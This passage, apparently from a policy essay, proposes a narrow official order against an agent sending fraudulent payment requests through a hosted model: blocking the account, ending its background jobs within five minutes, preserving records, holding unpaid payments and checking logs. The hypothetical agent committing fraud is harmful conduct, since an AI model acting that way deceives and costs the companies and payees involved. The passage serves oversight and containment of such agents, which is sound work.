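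Suppose an agent at a large company is sending fraudulent payment requests through a hosted model. A good order would require the provider to refuse new calls from the named account, end its background jobs within five minutes, and preserve the records. Officials would also ask the payment company to hold anything not yet paid. This would be better than an order to shut down the model, which would cut off every other customer and leave the requests already in the queue. Officials could then compare the provider's usage log with the payment company's records, and widen the order if either showed activity after the deadline.
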